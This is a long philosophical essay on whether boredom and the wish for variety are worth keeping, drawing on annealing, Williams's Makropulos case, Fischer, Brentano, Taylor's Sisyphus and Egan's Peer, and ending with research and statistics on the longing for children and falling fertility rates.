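At a temperature of 1, the search accepts a step that lowers the score by 1 about 37 per cent of the time, since e^(−1) is 0.37. At a temperature of 0.2, it accepts the same step 0.7 per cent of the time, since e^(−5) is 0.007.

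Suppose four positions in a row have values of 5, 4, 3 and 8, and the search is at the 5. If it accepted only improvements, it would stay there. To reach the 8, it has to accept two losses of 1. When both moves are proposed, it accepts them about 14 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but about once in 22,000 times at a temperature of 0.2. So a search that stays at a low temperature will probably miss the 8.

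Boredom might do something similar in a person's life. Somebody with a decent job gets bored, leaves, spends a year earning less and enjoying their work less, and ends up in a job they like far better. If they had accepted only immediate improvements, they would have stayed. On this account, boredom helps people escape local optima rather than being one itself.

*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) offers some support from computer simulations. Yu and colleagues built artificial agents that chose actions to learn how their surroundings worked. They argue that an agent attracted to interesting outcomes but unable to tire of them would become obsessed with a few, so they gave some agents a form of boredom, which lowered the value of an outcome as the agent learned to predict it. These agents consistently built better models of their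 surroundings than agents with curiosity alone. This shows that boredom can help an agent learn, but the agents had no other goal, so it remains open how useful boredom would be to an agent with other aims.

The comparison with annealing has limits. Annealing picks its steps at random, while bored people tend to look for something that will engage them. Engineers also lower the temperature until the search settles, because at a high temperature it would keep moving away from the best solution it had found. If boredom is only a device of this kind, people should want less of it as they become surer that they have found a good life, and eventually perhaps none. *Utopic Nightmares* proposed something close to this.

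### Whether an agent that knew everything would need boredom

In the discussion below the reply, the *Utopic Nightmares* author argued that people in the imagined future would understand their own minds well enough to recognise a local optimum, so they wouldn't need an unpleasant feeling to drive them out of it.

Another reader objected that the only way to recognise a local optimum is to move far enough away from it. This isn't true in general. Anyone can prove that the highest value of −(x − 3)² is 0, at x = 3, without trying any other number, because a square is never negative. An agent that knew exactly how good every possible life would be could likewise identify the best one without trying the others. But nobody has a formula for the value of a life, and people learn much of what they know about other ways of living by trying them. So the objection holds for real people, though not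 for the all-knowing agent in the example.

The same reader had a better argument: dinosaurs were well adapted until conditions changed. This is close to Tyler's point about a changing world. An agent that could predict every such change would still not need boredom, since it could plan its moves in advance, but it would have to know the whole future, including the effects of whatever other agents discover.

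*Utopic Nightmares* then argued that people with complete control over their experience wouldn't have to search for a higher position, because they could raise the ground under their feet until it was as high as their minds allowed. In the toy model, this means making *c* positive. *Against Against Boredom* had already rejected this move, arguing that it improves the agent's feelings but not its well-being. R goes up but V stays the same, so the agent only thinks its situation is better.

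This rejoinder depends on V being a good measure of well-being, which there is reason to doubt. V counts the futures an agent could reach, whether or not any of them is worth having. Someone who marries, has a child or spends ten years on the piano closes off many possible futures, and may be much better off. Someone who avoided all such commitments to keep every option open would have a high V and a rather empty life. The post says its writer doesn't exactly believe the theory, and concedes that an existing bias against boredom doesn't show how people ought to be. It relies instead on Chesterton's fence and on the fear that people who were content with boredom would stop growing. The appeal to Chesterton's fence would lose its force once people understood what boredom does, but the fear about growth would remain for anyone who values growth.

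One reader of *Utopic Nightmares* holds creativity as a terminal value, and said that living in a finite cycle of states would therefore be morally equivalent to death. The writer asked whether the reader would accept a way to feel the thrill of discovery directly if there were no new truths left to find. The reader refused, and compared it to a drug that would make someone infinitely happy forever. Full knowledge might remove the need for boredom as a search device, but this reader would still object to repetition.

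### Contentment could be a local optimum too

The charge against boredom applies equally well to people's tendencies that favour repetition, such as an aversion to mental effort. Trudel and colleagues mention the idea that humans are "cognitive misers", who think as little as a task allows. This tendency probably evolved too, since saving energy would have helped ancestors who were often short of food. If a slow, shortsighted search produced both the dislike of repetition and the tendency towards it, its shortsightedness gives the pianist no reason to favour one over the other.

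Contentment also has a practical disadvantage. Boredom gives people some prompt to find out whether life could be better. Contented people lack that prompt because they feel the same whether they have found the best life available to them or settled early for a lesser one. Suppose a man who plays one computer game every evening removes his capacity for boredom. He will then be as satisfied with the game as he would have been with anything else he happened to be doing that week. If there was something he would have enjoyed much more, he is now less likely to find it.

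He could protect himself by arranging to try something different every few months, whether or not he felt like it. This would serve part of boredom's purpose with less suffering. So the argument supports keeping some way of noticing better options, but it doesn't show that the way has to be unpleasant. It also doesn't apply to a person who has already looked carefully at other options and come back to the same game.

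### What evidence would decide

Biologists could test whether selection got stuck by simulating foragers whose tendency to move on changes by small mutations. If the populations kept evolving a crude urge to leave, while a programmer-designed forager did much better in the same world, that would be some evidence that selection got stuck. The evidence would be stronger if designs between the two did worse than the crude urge. Even a clear result would be evidence only about fitness.

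A more useful experiment would test whether people can trust their boredom now. Researchers could recruit people who are bored with a job or a course and can't decide whether to leave, and ask each of them to let a coin toss decide. A year or more later, they could compare those who left with those who stayed. If those who left were no better off, by their own account and by other measures, boredom would look like a poor guide to such decisions. It might still be a good guide to smaller ones, such as when to put down a book.

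Danckert and Elpidorou suggest another test, in which experimenters would change how engaging people expect a task to be and then vary how repetitive the tasks are. If people with low expectations felt no boredom even during very repetitive tasks, repetition itself would not be what they dislike. Someone who wanted to be bored less often could try changing their expectations first.

The pianist who relies on her boredom can test whether she should. After she tires of the prelude, she can keep playing it for another month, then leave it for a month, and listen to recordings from both months. If she keeps improving while bored, she has learned to give the feeling less weight.

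## Whether repeated goods lose their worth, and whether to remove one's own boredom

Suppose the pianist finds that her boredom is a bad guide to her practice, and a doctor offers to cure it. After the cure, she would play the same prelude every morning with as much delight as she felt the first time. She would lose nothing by accepting if repetition is bad only because it feels bad, but if it makes a life worse in some other way, the cure would only stop her from noticing the harm.

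### Elina Makropulos and the limits of a character

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any life would run into this trouble if it lasted long enough. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, drank an elixir of life. By Williams's reckoning, she has been 42 for 300 years. She has grown cold and indifferent, and singing means no more to her than silence. She refuses another dose and dies.

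Williams explains her state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. People have conditional desires only on the assumption that they will be alive, as when someone wants painkillers for as long as the illness lasts. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives a person a reason to be alive in the first place. Elina has none left, because everything that could matter to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Williams thinks anyone who lived for ever would face a dilemma:

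1. If your character stays the same, only a limited range of things can engage you, and in time you will exhaust them.
2. If your character changes enough for new things to engage you, your present concerns give you no reason to look forward to that life, and it may not even be yours.

Aaron Smuts objected that people take up new interests as they drop old ones and remain the same people. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, thinks this misreads Williams, who can allow for new interests as long as there are limits on what a given person could come to care about. If the possible interests are finite in number and each takes a finite time to exhaust, an endless life will outlast them all. That is a better argument, but its premise that the number of interests is finite is hard to establish.

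Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, finds a different problem. Williams seems to hold that someone remains the same person over time only if they keep some of their categorical desires. If Elina has lost all of hers, then the bored woman on the stage isn't Elina.

Williams's remarks about curing boredom are the most important part of the essay for the pianist. In a passage that Gorman quotes, Williams describes the immortal's boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to how little her surroundings offer her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he also says failing to be bored can show that someone isn't noticing or reflecting enough. So Williams thinks that imagining the immortal without boredom only makes her less aware of her circumstances, without improving them.

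Gorman supports this by distinguishing boredom from the lack of categorical desires that provokes it. A sleeper who never wakes and has no categorical desires isn't bored, so boredom can't simply be the lack of them. It is an emotional reaction to that lack, and a drug could remove the reaction without giving the person any categorical desires.

But people sometimes perceive things that aren't there, as when someone with tinnitus hears ringing. To show that boredom reveals a fault in a repetitive life, we need to say what the fault is without mentioning boredom. Williams can say that Elina has no reason to go on, but he can't say that of the cured pianist, who wakes up every morning eager to play.

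In another reply, he suggests that we could keep an immortal man content at every moment by removing whatever would remind him of other interests and possibilities. If the doctor's cure worked like that, the pianist would understand less about music, and this would be a real loss. But a cure could also let her remember everything else she used to play, know exactly why her friends enjoy it, and still want the prelude.

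### Pleasures that come back

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A self-exhausting pleasure leaves a person with little or no wish to have it again. For example, someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can might see no point in climbing it again. Repeatable pleasures include good food, music, sex and prayer. Fischer thinks these could give someone a reason to live for ever, provided they are suitably spaced over time (summarised on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, 2020).

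Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Repetition doesn't always bore people, then, though in this case that may be largely because thirst returns every day and makes water delightful again. Selection would have favored appetites for food, drink and sex that recover, since an ancestor who lost interest in food after one excellent meal would have starved. Curiosity about a particular fact doesn't recover in the same way. Once you know how a murder was done, you can't want to find out again unless you forget.

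Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also think that people who expect boredom wrongly picture life as a library with a fixed number of books. New novels appear faster than anyone can read them, and new diseases emerge while researchers are curing the old ones. This is a good answer to the fear that an immortal would run out of things to do, but it doesn't help defend repetition, because it relies on an endless supply of novelty.

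Shelly Kagan raises a more relevant worry. He imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years and meets a problem that is new to them, but not in a way that can still engage them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan treats art and mathematics as if people valued them only for the insights they gain. By contrast, nobody says that they have had many friends and so have nothing more to get out of friendship.

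Neither side has much evidence about very long lives. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a person immune to ageing and disease would live an average of 5,775 years before a fatal accident. Someone who ate the same favourite dinner once a week for that long would eat it about 300,000 times, but no one has yet lived long enough to eat it even 7,000 times.

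Whether an immortal life would become boring probably depends on the person. Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, observes that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are content with what looks like very little. She suggests that living on and on would be bad for people who have few interests and tend to get bored, which is a fact about them rather than about human life as such. Jon Thompson likewise argued in 2018 that our tendency to boredom is contingent. Gorman accepts that some people might enjoy an immortal life, but thinks nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

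If the tendency to tire of repetition is contingent, a person could be rid of it. Williams would then be wrong that tedium is inevitable, but a person who never tired of repetition might still be missing something. The philosopher Matthew Sternberg, who presents a podcast on death and meaning, reads Fischer as hinting that repetition can't use up the value of anything good in itself. This may well be true of each hearing of a prelude taken alone, since the thousandth could be just like the first. But a life contains many such experiences, and its value might depend on how they fit together.

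### Variety as a good in its own right

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, and his American interpreter Roderick Chisholm held that, other things being equal, two different goods are better together than two that are alike. Suppose an hour with a certain painting is worth as much as an hour with a certain sonata. On this principle, someone who spends an hour on each has a better afternoon than someone who spends two hours on the painting, even if the second person enjoys every minute. Chisholm's *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986) gives a critical account of Brentano's theory.

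The principle makes sense only if a whole can be worth more or less than we would expect from its parts. Philosophers call such a whole an organic unity. Lemos (2010), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, considers it a merit of Chisholm's definition that it doesn't require adding up values. The definition relies instead on defeat. Roughly, a whole defeats some of the goodness of one of its parts if the part is better than the whole, and the difference isn't simply due to something bad elsewhere in the whole.

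Brentano and Chisholm's principle implies only that hearing the prelude twice is less good than hearing it once and then hearing something else equally fine. It doesn't imply that hearing the prelude once is better than hearing it twice, which would be true if repetition defeated the prelude's goodness.

The principle also doesn't specify how much better the varied pair is. On the earlier figures, the prelude is worth 1 unit and the pianist's second-favourite piece 0.8. Playing the prelude twice is worth 2, while playing both pieces is worth 1.8 plus whatever variety adds. The varied pair is better only if variety adds more than 0.2, and the principle doesn't determine whether it does.

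People who compare the two afternoons tend to prefer the mixed one, but they may be imagining that the second hour with the painting would be less enjoyable, even though the example is supposed to hold enjoyment equal. If we carefully imagine the second hour as fresh as the first, the advantage of the mixed afternoon is much less obvious. We would also expect creatures with an evolved liking for variety to prefer the mixed afternoon, so the preference on its own gives the principle only weak support.

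### Exact copies

Ordinary repetitions are never exact, because people remember the earlier ones. A pianist, for example, remembers that she played the same prelude yesterday. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *goldfish pool immortality* (2014) suggests that forgetting could make exact repetition possible. Fish with a very short memory could swim round the same pool for a century and meet each other as strangers every time. If people forgot as quickly, they could repeat even the pleasure of meeting someone for the first time.

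Imagine a woman who lives the same wonderful day about 29,000 times over eighty years. She forgets it each night, so she is never bored. If only the feel of each moment matters, her life is as good as one with 29,000 different days that were just as pleasant. Many people will find this hard to believe. But she also can't finish anything that takes more than a day, or get to know anyone for longer than that. These losses could explain the reaction even if repetition itself isn't bad.

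Nick Bostrom's "Quantity of Experience" (2006) makes the comparison cleaner by putting the copies in different brains. Suppose two brains are in exactly the same state, so that having one feels just like having the other. Bostrom argues that there are two experiences, rather than one experience with two physical bases. If the universe is large and varied enough, every experience a human being could have occurs somewhere. If copies made no difference, relieving a patient's agony would achieve nothing, since the same agony would still be going on elsewhere. That seems absurd, so he concludes that each copy counts as a further experience. He also argues that there could be a fraction of an extra experience, for example while one brain is gradually splitting into two.

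This argument is about how many experiences there are, so someone could accept it and still think that a second identical pleasure adds less value than the first. But it is hard to discount repeated pain in the same way. If two people suffer exactly the same agony, nobody would give the second less morphine just because the first had already had that experience. Anyone who discounts repeated pleasures but not repeated pains has to explain the difference.

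One explanation is that variety matters only within a single life. On this view, a person's pleasures can be too much like each other, but it doesn't matter if they are like a stranger's. Bostrom's patients would then pose no problem, though the pianist's thousandth morning might still be worth less than her first.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, raised a related problem in "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" (2009). Most people wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, or a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. The pattern is the same, but we call the first boredom and the second scope insensitivity, which means failing to respond to the size of what is at stake. Yudkowsky had praised boredom as worth protecting but treated scope insensitivity as an error to correct. Dai asked what justifies treating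 them so differently.

Some arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose the first instance of a good is worth 1 and each later one is worth 0.9 times the one before. The total value of *n* instances is then

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which never reaches 10, however large *n* is. For viewings of a film this may even be generous. For lives it would be monstrous. Saving a hundred people would score 9.9997, and saving a million would score less than a thousandth of a point more.

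A natural answer is that the film loses its worth because the same viewer sees it each time, whereas each stranger has only one life to lose. This works well for ordinary cases, but it is less clear what to say about a hundred exact copies of one person, all living through the same day. If each copy is a separate person, then each has a claim to be saved, however similar they are. The woman who forgets each day is one person, so the answer allows us to discount her repeated mornings, even though from the inside they are as separate as the lives of the hundred copies.

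Dai's comparison is therefore a problem for the view that repeated experiences lose value *because they are alike*, but not for the simpler view that the film loses value because the viewer enjoys it less. A rescued stranger doesn't enjoy being alive any less because others were rescued too. On the simpler view, the doctor's cure would restore the prelude's full worth.

### A dull life that doesn't feel dull

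Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people can reshape their own minds. Nobody there would need to feel bored, because anyone could switch the feeling off. Bostrom therefore distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life, since a life might be boring even if the person living it was fascinated. If this is a fault at all, adjusting moods can't fix it.

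Bostrom questions whether present lives do well by this second standard, even though they may seem to do better by it than utopian lives would. If a life is interesting because of the profoundly new things discovered in it, most of the interest comes very early. A baby discovers that there is a world, that it contains solid objects, and that some of those objects are other people. Few discoveries in adult life are as profound. By forty, people have long been used to much less novelty of this kind, and they seldom regard the change as a disaster.

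This makes it harder to condemn the cured pianist. Her friend, who learns a new sonata every month, has also sat at a keyboard learning pieces for thirty years. How repetitive either life looks depends on how finely one describes it, so anyone who thinks that interest is good in itself has to say which level of detail counts. This counts against treating "her life is boring" as a plain fact that the cure would hide from her. It doesn't show that the value of interest is unreal, since beauty also depends on how closely one looks.

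### Sisyphus acquires a taste for stones

Whatever standard we use to judge lives, the doctor's offer also involves changing what someone wants. The American philosopher Richard Taylor discussed an extreme case in *Good and Evil* (1970). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor supposes that the gods take pity on him and put something in his veins that gives him a strong desire to roll stones. His work is as repetitive and useless as before, but now he has exactly what he wants for eternity.

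Taylor compares this with the lives of animals. In certain caves in New Zealand, glow-worms spend months luring insects with their light. They then turn into winged adults, which mate, lay eggs and soon die, and the next generation repeats the cycle, as glow-worms have done for millions of years. Taylor thinks that human life follows much the same pattern, although our tasks are more varied and our children take them over from us.

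Taylor also imagines that the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus uses them to build a beautiful temple that lasts for ever. Taylor argues that once Sisyphus had finished, he would have nothing left to do but look at it, and he would be bored. Taylor concludes that achievement can't be what gives a life its point. He thinks the point comes from within, when creatures do what it is in them to do.

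Natural selection implanted desires in the glow-worm roughly as the gods implanted in Sisyphus a desire to roll stones. It also implanted desires in us, so if an implanted desire can't make an activity worthwhile, we should wonder whether most of our own activities are worthwhile. Taylor accepts the comparison and is not troubled by it, because he thinks the source of a desire makes no difference to whether acting on it gives a life meaning.

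The philosopher Susan Wolf disagrees. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a meaningful life requires people to engage actively in things worth engaging in. She doubts that the contented Sisyphus is better off than the miserable one. The gods' drug might have deluded him, so that he sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it might have damaged his intelligence or imagination until he could no longer see what was lacking. In either case we might pity him more than before.

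Wolf's second explanation is close to Williams's point about reduced awareness, and can be answered in the same way. The drug might leave Sisyphus's mind intact, so that he knows rolling stones is useless and remembers better ways to live, but likes rolling them anyway. Wolf would reply that being fulfilled by something involves seeing it as good in some way, so a clear-headed Sisyphus could enjoy his work without finding it fulfilling. That seems right about some activities, since a man can enjoy eating crisps all evening without thinking it worthwhile. But the clear-headed Sisyphus would still enjoy himself forever, which is much better than being miserable forever.

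Wolf's view also relies on a standard of worth that doesn't depend on what Sisyphus wants, and constructivists such as Street would deny that there is one. Even if Wolf is right about the standard, it counts against useless activity rather than repetition. A nurse who gives the same vaccination two hundred times a day is doing repetitive but worthwhile work. The pianist's mornings fall somewhere between the nurse's work and Sisyphus's, because she isn't helping anyone but Bach's prelude is worth attention in a way that a stone isn't.

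### Peer's table legs

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) describes a character who gives himself the equivalent of the drug. Peer is a Copy, a person who exists as software and can edit his own mind. He has set up a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. In one scene, he has made more than 160,000 wooden table legs in his workshop and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, his passion was higher mathematics, and he proved new results in group theory. Earlier still, he wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain.

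Over the centuries Peer has had far more variety than any human being, so someone who values variety across a whole life has no complaint. He isn't bored, and nobody forced the arrangement on him. Readers are often still disturbed by him, apparently because it makes no difference to him whether he spends a century on theorems or on table legs. His interest doesn't respond to anything about mathematics or wood, and the program that chose them could just as well have chosen stones.

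Frankfurt holds that a person who cares about something wants to go on caring about it. By that test, Peer doesn't really care about table legs, since he expects to lose the desire and doesn't mind, though he may care about his programme of changing enthusiasms. He also faces the second horn of Williams's dilemma, because the man who loves table legs has little reason to look forward to whatever obsession comes next. Peer might answer that he looks forward to being enthralled, no matter by what, as many people do when they choose a holiday.

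The pianist's case is milder. Her cure would leave her with a taste she already has and remove one that competes with it. It probably wouldn't make her a different person either. Mitchell-Yellin reports studies suggesting that people's judgements about whether someone is still the same person depend more on moral traits than on other characteristics. Her friends would be more likely to say "she's not the person I knew" if she had become cruel than if she had stopped liking new music and now liked the same piece every day.

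### Which values should judge the change

The pianist could ask the doctor for one of two treatments. The first takes away the unpleasant feeling of boredom but leaves her wish for variety intact. She will still choose new pieces, because she wants them, and she will suffer less when she can't have them. Her present values give her no strong reason to refuse this treatment, unless she relies on the feeling for information.

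The other treatment, like the one *Utopic Nightmares* discusses, removes the wish for variety itself. Suppose she now counts a varied week as better by 0.3 units a day, on top of the 1 unit of enjoyment she gets from the prelude and the 0.8 from the other piece.

| Judged by | Alternating the two pieces | Playing only the prelude |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 1 |
| Her values after treatment | 0.9 | 1 |

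After treatment she would play only the prelude. That life is worse than her current one by her present values, but better by her later values. She can't settle the matter by averaging the rows, because that would assume both sets of values deserve equal weight, which is what she is trying to decide.

Her present values are the obvious standard for this decision, since she has no others to decide with. If she wants variety for its own sake, she has a reason to keep that desire, just as she would have a reason to stop someone from burning her music. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs the land away in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Many people admire him. But if people should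 always follow their present values, they can protect their worst traits in the same way. A snobbish teenager could bind himself never to enjoy popular music, and a bigot could keep himself from ever learning to like his neighbours.

The pianist could instead defer to her *later* values, which she often has good reason to trust. People who don't yet like coffee or chamber music sometimes make an effort to, because those who do like it seem to have found something in it. But she would be glad afterwards to have taken any treatment that creates its own approval, even a drug that made her love rolling stones. Her later approval also may not help her choose, because she would approve of refusing the treatment too. If she refuses, she will still want variety next year and be glad that she kept that desire.

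She might accept only changes that both her present and later values support. This would rule out the stones and allow the first treatment, which spares her a feeling she dislikes now and wouldn't miss later. But this cautious rule blocks any change that her present values don't support, whatever those values are, so it would have stopped the bigot from reforming.

Alternatively, she could change slowly and stop as soon as she disliked the direction. People's tastes generally change this way. Suppose each month's treatment weakens her wish for variety by 5 per cent. She loses almost nothing by her present values in the first step, and by the time she considers the second, she minds the loss a little less. After 45 months only a tenth of the wish is left. She has approved every step, but she would have refused the end result at the start. If each step partly caused her to approve the next,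 it is doubtful that her approvals add up to approval of the whole change.

She could also judge the treatment by a standard that doesn't belong to either version of her. If only enjoyment matters, she should take the treatment and gain 0.1 units a day. If Brentano and Chisholm are right that variety is good in itself, and *b* is large enough, she should refuse. By such a standard, the bigot's present values and the stone-roller's later ones could both be bad. It would settle her choice if she could be sure that it existed and what it was, but realists and constructivists disagree about whether such standards exist, and the considerations in favour of variety are too weak to give her much confidence about what the right one is.

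Constructivism doesn't settle the choice either, unless she is mistaken about what variety does for her, because the answer depends on which values she starts reflecting from. Her present values will probably lead her to keep the wish for variety, but if she loses that wish and then reflects from the values she has left, she will find no reason to restore it.

In practice she has to begin with her present values, because any reason she accepts for trusting another judge must appeal to something she already cares about. But those values include more than the wish for variety. She may also want to suffer less, to be open to tastes she hasn't acquired, or to avoid being trapped by an old preference, and she could give up the wish for any of these reasons. The bigot may likewise care enough about fairness to welcome a change in himself. If he cares about nothing that conflicts with his bigotry,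 he is like Gibbard's Caligula, and his present values give him no reason to change.

If the treatment is reversible, she can learn more before she decides. She could take it for a month, keep a diary, let the treatment wear off, and then read the diary. She would have to arrange in advance for the treatment to end, since by the end of the month she might see no reason to stop. From the diary she could learn whether the treatment had dulled her hearing of the music or only removed her impatience with it, but she would still have to decide how much to mind having played one piece thirty times.

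## What reflection does to the drive to reproduce

A doctor who could remove the pianist's wish for variety could presumably also remove someone's wish for a child. A couple who had spent years in fertility clinics without success might agree to this, but hardly any parents would let the doctor remove their love for the children they already have. We therefore need to consider the parts of the drive to reproduce separately, because people who learn that the drive evolved have different reasons for keeping each part.

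Sexual desire seldom depends on a belief that an evolutionary explanation could overturn. Two people who want each other don't usually treat the desire as evidence of anything, so they lose nothing by learning that it spread because it led to conception. The explanation can still help someone who does treat a desire as evidence. A married man strongly drawn to a colleague may become less inclined to take the strength of the feeling as a sign that they belong together.

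Attachment to existing children survives reflection best. A child's hunger is a reason to feed her, whatever made her father notice it. But selection may also have favoured parents who gave less care to a child who was unlikely to live. A father who notices that he is neglecting a sickly son can reject that tendency because he loves the boy, even though the tendency and the love may both have evolved.

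Concern for the number of one's descendants holds up worst under reflection. Many people who have it seem to want to live on, and passing on their genes can't give them that. A man might say he simply likes the thought of two hundred great-grandchildren, and no biological fact proves him wrong. But if he donated sperm a hundred times to get them, he would miss nearly everything other people hope for from having children.

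The wish for a child is harder to judge. People have it for many reasons, and researchers have only recently begun to study it.

### The longing for a baby

The Finnish family researcher Anna Rotkirch analysed 106 stories that women wrote in 2006 about longing for a baby. *Baby Fever* (2012), a blog post on early research in this area, reprints her summary. For some women, the longing was part of a generally caring personality. For others, it came as a surprise and was largely physical, and some described "empty arms". The post also reprints the results of a 2007 survey of 1,560 Finns on whether they had ever strongly wished for a child of their own.

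| Answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21.7% | 42.4% |
| Once or a few times | 49.8% | 44.9% |
| Often | 28.5% | 12.7% |

Some of those who answered "no" were young. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Baby Fever* (Bet On It) that among people in their thirties, only 14 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men had never felt the wish. Caplan suspects most men would give up having children for the right price and most women would not, but the survey had no question about this.

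*Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues, 2011) found that about one man in three first felt a longing for a baby when he was already trying to have one. For these men, the longing can't be what made them decide to have a child.

Kansas State University's *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011) describes how the psychologist Gary Brase and his wife Sandra tested three explanations of the longing for a baby. People might want babies because society teaches them to, because their urge to care for any cute baby makes them want one, or because the longing evolved to signal a good time to have a child. The Brases surveyed 337 students and 853 people recruited online. Neither beliefs about gender roles nor misplaced nurturing explained much. The better predictors of how much people wanted a baby were pleasant experiences such as cuddling one, unpleasant ones such as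 tantrums and nappies, and what they thought they would have to give up. Women reported wanting a baby more often than wanting sex, and men reported the reverse.

These results are compatible with an evolved signal but don't establish one, since people could also learn from experience that babies are delightful or exhausting. *Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch, 2026) reports that a much smaller share of Finns in 2023 than in 2007 said they had ever felt the longing. Sixteen years is far too short for selection to have caused the drop, so even if the longing evolved, it must be sensitive to circumstances.

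Rotkirch's article gives some idea of which circumstances affect the longing for a child. About one person in seven first felt it when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and about as many when a friend or relative had a baby. In an American experiment, young adults who looked at happy pictures of parents and children reported a stronger longing than those who didn't. Finnish records show that people had their first child earlier if a parent or sibling had died, and later if they stood to lose more income.

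Knowing about triggers like these is more useful to a reflective person than knowing the evolutionary story. Suppose a woman holds her friend's new baby and by the evening badly wants one of her own. If she knows that this often happens, she can wait to see whether the wish lasts. But she shouldn't simply dismiss it, because the visit may have taught her something about family life. The singer Charli XCX, whose song about such a visit Rotkirch discusses, told an interviewer that her worry about missing out was "biological and social programming". Even if it was, she could still have been right that she would miss something.

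### How many children people have and want

The total fertility rate, demographers' usual measure of births, is the number of children the average woman would have if a single year's birth rates held throughout her childbearing years. In 2025 it was 1.39 in England and Wales, according to ONS's *Births in England and Wales* (2026), and a record low of 1.14 in Japan, according to Japan Today's *Japan births, fertility rate at record lows in 2025*. South Korea's rate rose from 0.75 to 0.80, according to statistics ministry figures in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

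We can calculate the US fertility rate from the provisional figures for each age group in *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026). From ages 10–14 up to the late forties, the yearly births per 1,000 women are 0.1, 11.7, 52.2, 85.6, 96.2, 55.1, 12.8 and 1.1, which add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so at these rates 1,000 women would have 5 × 314.8 = 1,574 children, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal, reprinted in To Vima, calculated the same figure.

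The world fertility rate fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that it is now no higher than 2.19, and that a rate of about 2.20 would keep the world's population steady (Qazinform, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*). They admit that the difference is within the margin of error, but they expect the decline to continue. Rates are also low in some countries that are not rich, such as Thailand (0.87 in 2025) and Colombia (1.01).

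Some people have fewer children than they want, so having few children doesn't show that someone has thought about the drive to reproduce and rejected it. UNFPA (2025), the United Nations agency for reproductive health, commissioned a survey of some 14,000 people in 14 countries. One in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and most of these expected to have fewer. Among people over 50, 40 per cent said they hadn't had the number they wanted. According to UN News (2025), more than half of respondents named economic obstacles, and 39 per cent said money was the main reason they had or would have fewer children than they would like.

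Births are no better as evidence that people approve of having children. In the same survey, one in three adults had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and one in five had faced pressure to have children they didn't want.

Even the number of children people say they want is an uncertain guide. Someone who answers "two" may already have taken housing costs into account, and may also be repeating what people around them consider normal. The total fertility rate also drops for a while if women have the same number of children but have them later. None of these surveys asked people whether they had considered where their wish for children came from, as reflective endorsement requires.

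Researchers could test whether learning the origin of the wish for a child changes it. They could explain the evolution of parental motives to half of a group of childless adults, teach the other half something unrelated, and ask both halves a year later how much they wanted a child. If the explanation made no difference, that would be good evidence that the wish doesn't usually rest on a mistake about its origin, but it wouldn't show that anyone ought to keep the wish.

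Gary Brase told Live Science that an economist would call having children "a horrible investment idea", while for a biologist it is the only thing that makes sense. Neither answer helps a prospective parent much, because the biologist is explaining why people want children and the economist is considering only the money.

### What raising a child is worth

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that raising a child gives an adult a kind of relationship that nothing else can replace. A young child depends on her parents completely, loves them without having chosen them and can't leave. Her parents have to judge what is good for her now and help her learn to judge for herself. Friends and spouses relate to each other as equals, and a teacher cares for a child only for part of the day and for a few years. A person who wants this relationship and would do it well has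 a good reason, unrelated to passing on genes, to become a parent.

A sceptic could object that selection would make parents find the relationship precious even if it weren't. This has some force against a parent who says only that it feels precious. But Brighouse and Swift point to features of the relationship, such as the child's dependence and the parent's responsibility, that someone with no wish for children can assess. A childless woman may agree that raising a child is worthwhile, just as she may agree that practising surgery is, and still have better things to do with her own life.

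Their argument supports parenthood without implying that everyone should be a parent. It also doesn't favour genetic children over adopted ones, because adoptive parents have the same responsibilities and intimacy.

### If there were no more children

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend on later generations more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but everyone now alive can live out a normal life. Scheffler conjectures that many people would become depressed and lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers would have an obvious reason to give up, since their work might take longer than humanity has left. He thinks people would also lose confidence in the point of art, scholarship and politics, and might even enjoy ordinary pleasures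 less.

In this scenario nobody dies early, so grief for friends and relatives can't explain the reaction. People must care whether other people will live after them, even though they would never meet most of them.

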